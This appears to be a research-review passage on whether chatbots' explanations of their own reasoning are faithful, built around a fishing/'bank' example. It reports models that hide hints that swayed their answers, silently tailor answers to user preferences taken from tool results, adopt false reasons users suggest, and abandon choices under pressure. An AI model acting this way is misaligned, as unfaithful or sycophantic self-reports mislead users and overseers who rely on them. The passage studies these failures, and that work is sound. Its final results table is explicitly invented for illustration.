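Some drift remained despite the penalty, whose strength is set by λ. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The training label, "would change", is then wrong for the trained model. If the model has only memorised its labels, it should still output "would change", but if its explanations follow its behaviour, it should output "would not change".

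The model's explanations mostly followed its current behaviour. Where the old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the current one 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories written in the first or third person, and 63% on decisions about whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model explained its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

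Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's explanation and its answer depend on the same internal states. They patched many combinations of layer and token and measured how much each patch shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's account of a cue can depend on the states through which the cue affects its answer, but it comes from a model trained for the purpose, and on one type of question.

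The model could also explain behaviour that its explanation training had not covered. Alongside that training, the researchers taught a version of the model answers to nonsense questions, but gave it no explanations of those answers. This version correctly predicted the effect of a hint for 90.5% of those questions and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions.

Why this happens is less clear. When the researchers replaced some labels with random wrong ones, explanations stopped following behaviour once fewer than about 70% of the labels fitted the current model. They conclude that labels have to stay close to what the model does. Yet training entirely on Llama's labels, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, well below that threshold, still produced explanations that fitted Qwen's current behaviour best, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. This may be because Llama's labels differ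 from Qwen's in systematic ways, while random errors have no pattern. The researchers also report that changing the learning rate gave results that didn't fit their explanation.

Hase and Potts take a related approach in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). According to Guo and colleagues, they train models to mention hint-like cues in their written reasoning, whereas Guo's team trained models to predict directly, without reasoning first.

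A chatbot with either kind of training might give a better answer to "Would you still have sent me to the river if I hadn't mentioned fishing?" But both kinds reward it for predicting whether its response would change, so redundant cues can mislead, just as they do when a user deletes one word. If "net" and "bucket" were still in the message, the chatbot could accurately say that removing "fishing" would have changed nothing, even if the word had contributed to its interpretation.

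## What can mislead the account

A chatbot's account of how it read a message can leave out something that affected the original answer. Text that arrived after the answer can also shape the account. In the fishing chat, the question "Was it because I said 'net'?" comes too late to change the answer "Fetch the net", but it can easily change the explanation.

### Cues that sway the answer and go unmentioned

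Researchers test for omissions by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me* how Turpin and others did this in 2023. They biased prompts towards certain answers, for example by making the answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models shifted their answers towards the bias but did not mention it in their written reasoning.

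In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others tested models that reason at length before answering. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account was not more likely to include everything that influenced the answer.

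Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The table gives the rates for two ways of scoring the same reasoning. The stricter method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser method counted any matching phrase and used a panel of three models to judge the rest.

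| Hint | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for their answer, so the results depend heavily on how mentions are scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on the strict measure, almost twice the figure from Chen's team. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

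Users see even less of a model's reasoning than researchers do, because many products hide or only summarise it. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them, only the hidden reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer did.

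Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt only required them to select an answer, so there was no particular reason for a short reply to list influences. A user who asks "Why?" might get a fuller account, but these experiments did not test that.

### Helpful cues are easier to miss

Anthropic stated in its reports on several Claude models that hint tests no longer worked because newer models rarely followed the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*. It reran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often but rarely mentioned them. However, for these and many other recent models, Redwood could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the hint.

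All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without help from the hint. After the researchers removed questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. In an older study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

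In ordinary reading, most cues are helpful. For example, "fishing" points to the right meaning of "bank", so it doesn't stand out as needing comment. A model's unprompted reasoning may therefore be least informative about helpful cues.

The rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. When Redwood had Claude 3 Opus judge DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score was close to the one from Chen's team, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same reasoning to be far more faithful. Anthropic says Opus 4.8's own written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. That can be true even if the reasoning omits hints, because reasoning that ends in "the answer is B" predicts the answer B whether or not it mentions the hint that led to it.

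### Cues from notes and files

A chatbot with access to a user's notes or email can pick up cues that the user never typed into the chat. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acknowledge such cues. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The cue was either a direct summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as messages, that implied it. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

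They measured how often an answer followed the user's preference while the reasoning recorded no decision to tailor it:

silent following = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For example, if 60% of answers followed the preference and the reasoning recorded that decision in 40% of those, 36% of all answers would follow the preference silently, with no record of the decision. In all 15 models tested, silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for cues that came through a tool. Among answers that followed a cue, the reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

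Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably fix the problem. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed the user's message without saying so. So even when asked to name its sources, a chatbot might use a stored note that the user lives beside a river to interpret "bank", but credit only the word "fishing".

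### What an omission shows

A model may fail to mention a cue because the cue's effect never took a form it could report. For example, Claude tracked line lengths without any number appearing in the Jacobian lens. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences of reasoning, mostly without being stated, so that no single sentence would be the place to acknowledge it. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the answer begins to shift.

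In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because a short text can't list every influence on a computation spread over billions of weights. They sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one response in a set that followed the hint also mentioned it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B did so nearly 90% of the time with sets of 16 responses, while two other small models stayed below 50%. Extra responses made little difference for hints in tags or visual markers.

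This supports their view less than it seems to. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent responses would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. A user normally gets one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They combined prompts and reasoning from runs with and without the hint, and measured the probability p of the hinted answer:

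direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

As an invented example, suppose the probability is 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points. The researchers found indirect effects even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning affected the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

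The researchers' automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of hints, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated other parts of their analysis using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the rest of an account is false. But if a user asks which word mattered and the account leaves that word out, the user gets a wrong impression, whether the chatbot concealed the word, shortened its account or had no access to what influenced it.

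### Questions that supply the reason

A user who asks "Was it because I said 'net'?" adds a possible reason to the context just before the chatbot explains itself. Because the word is in the conversation, the chatbot can agree without saying anything obviously false. It can then give a sensible explanation based on the suggestion, even if the word had little effect on its original reading.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested a similar kind of suggestion. Fifteen models compared pairs of responses, chose the better one in each pair and gave reasons. The next message calmly stated that they had chosen the other response and asked what made it stronger. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen Response B. After being told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear.

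Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models could still see their original choice and reasons, so they could catch the error by rereading. When the first reply contained only a label, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The reply "Fetch the net" also gives no reasons, so if the user later asks why the chatbot took "bank" to mean a riverbank, the transcript contains no earlier explanation to check a suggested reason against.

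Even a question that suggests no particular answer can wrongly assume that a chatbot made a choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes telling models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript and the same internal state, so the models made no choice that was specific to a run. When asked later, they still named an option, and their answers were spread across the ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. "What did you decide 'bank' meant?" similarly assumes that the chatbot made a decision. It probably did represent one sense more strongly than the other, but it could answer just as fluently if it hadn't.

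### When the user disagrees

If the user replies, "No, you just guessed," the chatbot may agree and produce a new account. Wu also tested this kind of pressure, with an experimenter who described the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, so models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned the choice under pressure.

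Sycophancy is the tendency to accommodate the user at the expense of sound judgment. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as a failure to weigh context properly, in which the chatbot gives too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. An assertion about the chatbot's own reasoning could have an especially strong effect, because the transcript often contains nothing that contradicts it.

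A user's specific suggestion and a general expression of doubt may affect a chatbot through different mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found attention heads that respond to a user's stated opinion, and disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy with little loss of factual accuracy. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one.

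A revised account isn't necessarily worse, since the first may have been wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can't finish reasoning, sycophancy and genuine correction look like one general tendency to change the answer. With enough room to reason, the two become distinct, and correction becomes the larger effect. A user who challenges an account should therefore let the chatbot reply at length and check whether it gives any reason for the new version besides the user's disagreement.

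A model can also recognize the right answer and still change its reasons. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a paper on questions about images, lists this as one sign of sycophantic reasoning. In one form, the model acknowledges the correct answer, then reinterprets the image to fit the user's mistaken belief.

These experiments tested factual answers, descriptions of images and preferences between texts. None tested a model's explanation of how it had read an earlier message, so their rates may not apply to such explanations. A model answering about facts or preferences has something to check a suggestion against. It may have less when it describes its own processing, so the problem could be worse there, but nobody has shown this directly.

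### Words the model did not write

A conversation can contain assistant turns that the current model didn't produce. A developer may have edited a reply, or the product may have switched models partway through. If another model had answered "Fetch the bucket" in the fishing chat, the current one would find those words after an assistant marker. If asked why, it might defend the answer by saying that the bucket was the more useful thing to bring home. In the work on the Jacobian lens, Claude usually argued for an option that researchers had forced it to choose.

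*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detect inserted text that is presented as their own. The researchers tested harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster video games, and kept only those that the model expressed consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked whether any of its text had come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was. It never identified unaltered text as inserted.

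Whether models noticed inserted text was partly separate from whether they resisted it. When an earlier turn was fabricated, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of cases, and recognised it but went along with it in 4%. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. An inserted sentence like "That sounds like a lovely day by the river" would probably go unnoticed, because its style is typical of a chatbot and it expresses no unusual preference.

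These rates are conservative because the models had to answer without reasoning. With the most helpful form of questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But models can wrongly claim or deny authorship. On transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work, while some other models were more likely to claim successful transcripts than failed ones.

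The named author of a text can affect a model's response more than the text's content. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the prompt presented that answer as its own. The bias largely disappeared when the prompt credited the same answer to another model. Young's experiment fits this pattern, because models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own supposed earlier answer.

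Working out what a strange word should have been is also different from knowing that someone inserted it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaces a word throughout a model's own reply and then lets the model continue. It separately scores whether the model remarks on the odd word, whether it still answers correctly, and whether it says that someone made a substitution.

### Readers who trust a fluent account

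An account that mentions fishing sounds right to anyone who knows that people fish beside rivers, so the user may assume it is accurate. The risk is greater after a leading question, because the chatbot may repeat the user's own theory in more confident words.

Experiments show that people can easily accept and defend text they didn't choose. Wu asked 50 participants to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant called it specific and accurate.

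A chatbot's agreement can also change how people judge themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which agreeable models made people more certain of their views and more likely to rate themselves as intelligent.

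These studies measured people's trust in their own choices and opinions, not in a chatbot's explanation of itself. They make it likely that people overtrust such explanations, but don't show how common this is. Careful attention may not be enough to prevent it. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the written reasoning improved its scores by at most 0.02.

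### Checking an account of the fishing chat

A user can avoid many of these influences by asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation, which some chat apps create when the user edits a message. Suppose the user's last question for this check is "Where should I look for it?" and the chatbot answers "By the river" in 20 out of 20 runs. This also confirms that the current model gives that answer itself, whoever wrote the one in the original transcript.

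1. After the answer, ask, "Which of my words, if any, led you to that place?" Repeat this in 20 copies. The question names no cue.
2. In 20 new copies, ask where the chatbot would have sent the user if the first message had said "went out" instead of "went fishing".
3. Make that change and run the conversation 20 times, without asking for an explanation.
4. In 20 more copies of the original, suggest a false reason: "Was it because I named Ana before Tom?" To confirm that it is false, run the conversation with "Tom and Ana went fishing" and see whether the answer stays the same.
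5. Compare the results.

The table gives invented results for four chatbots, each out of 20.

| Chatbot | Named "fishing" | Predicted the river without "fishing" | Chose the river without "fishing" | Accepted the false reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 18 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| C | 19 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| D | 19 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Chatbot A gives the most trustworthy account because it named a word that made a large difference, predicted the effect of removing that word, and rejected the false reason. But it may have worked all this out by rereading the conversation.

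Chatbot B did just as well until the user suggested a reason. Its account is still useful when the user hasn't suggested one, but its agreement with a suggested reason is almost no evidence for that reason, even if the reason is true.

Chatbot C was wrong about what the change would do, so the user shouldn't rely on its predictions. It may still be partly right that "fishing" led it to the river meaning, since "net" and "bucket" also suggest a river.

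Chatbot D got everything right, but the procedure can't show whether its account is faithful because the cues are redundant. In the original conversation, the model could have relied on "fishing", on the equipment or on both, and the row in the table would be the same in each case. More runs would make the counts more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require evidence from inside the model, such as results from activation patching.
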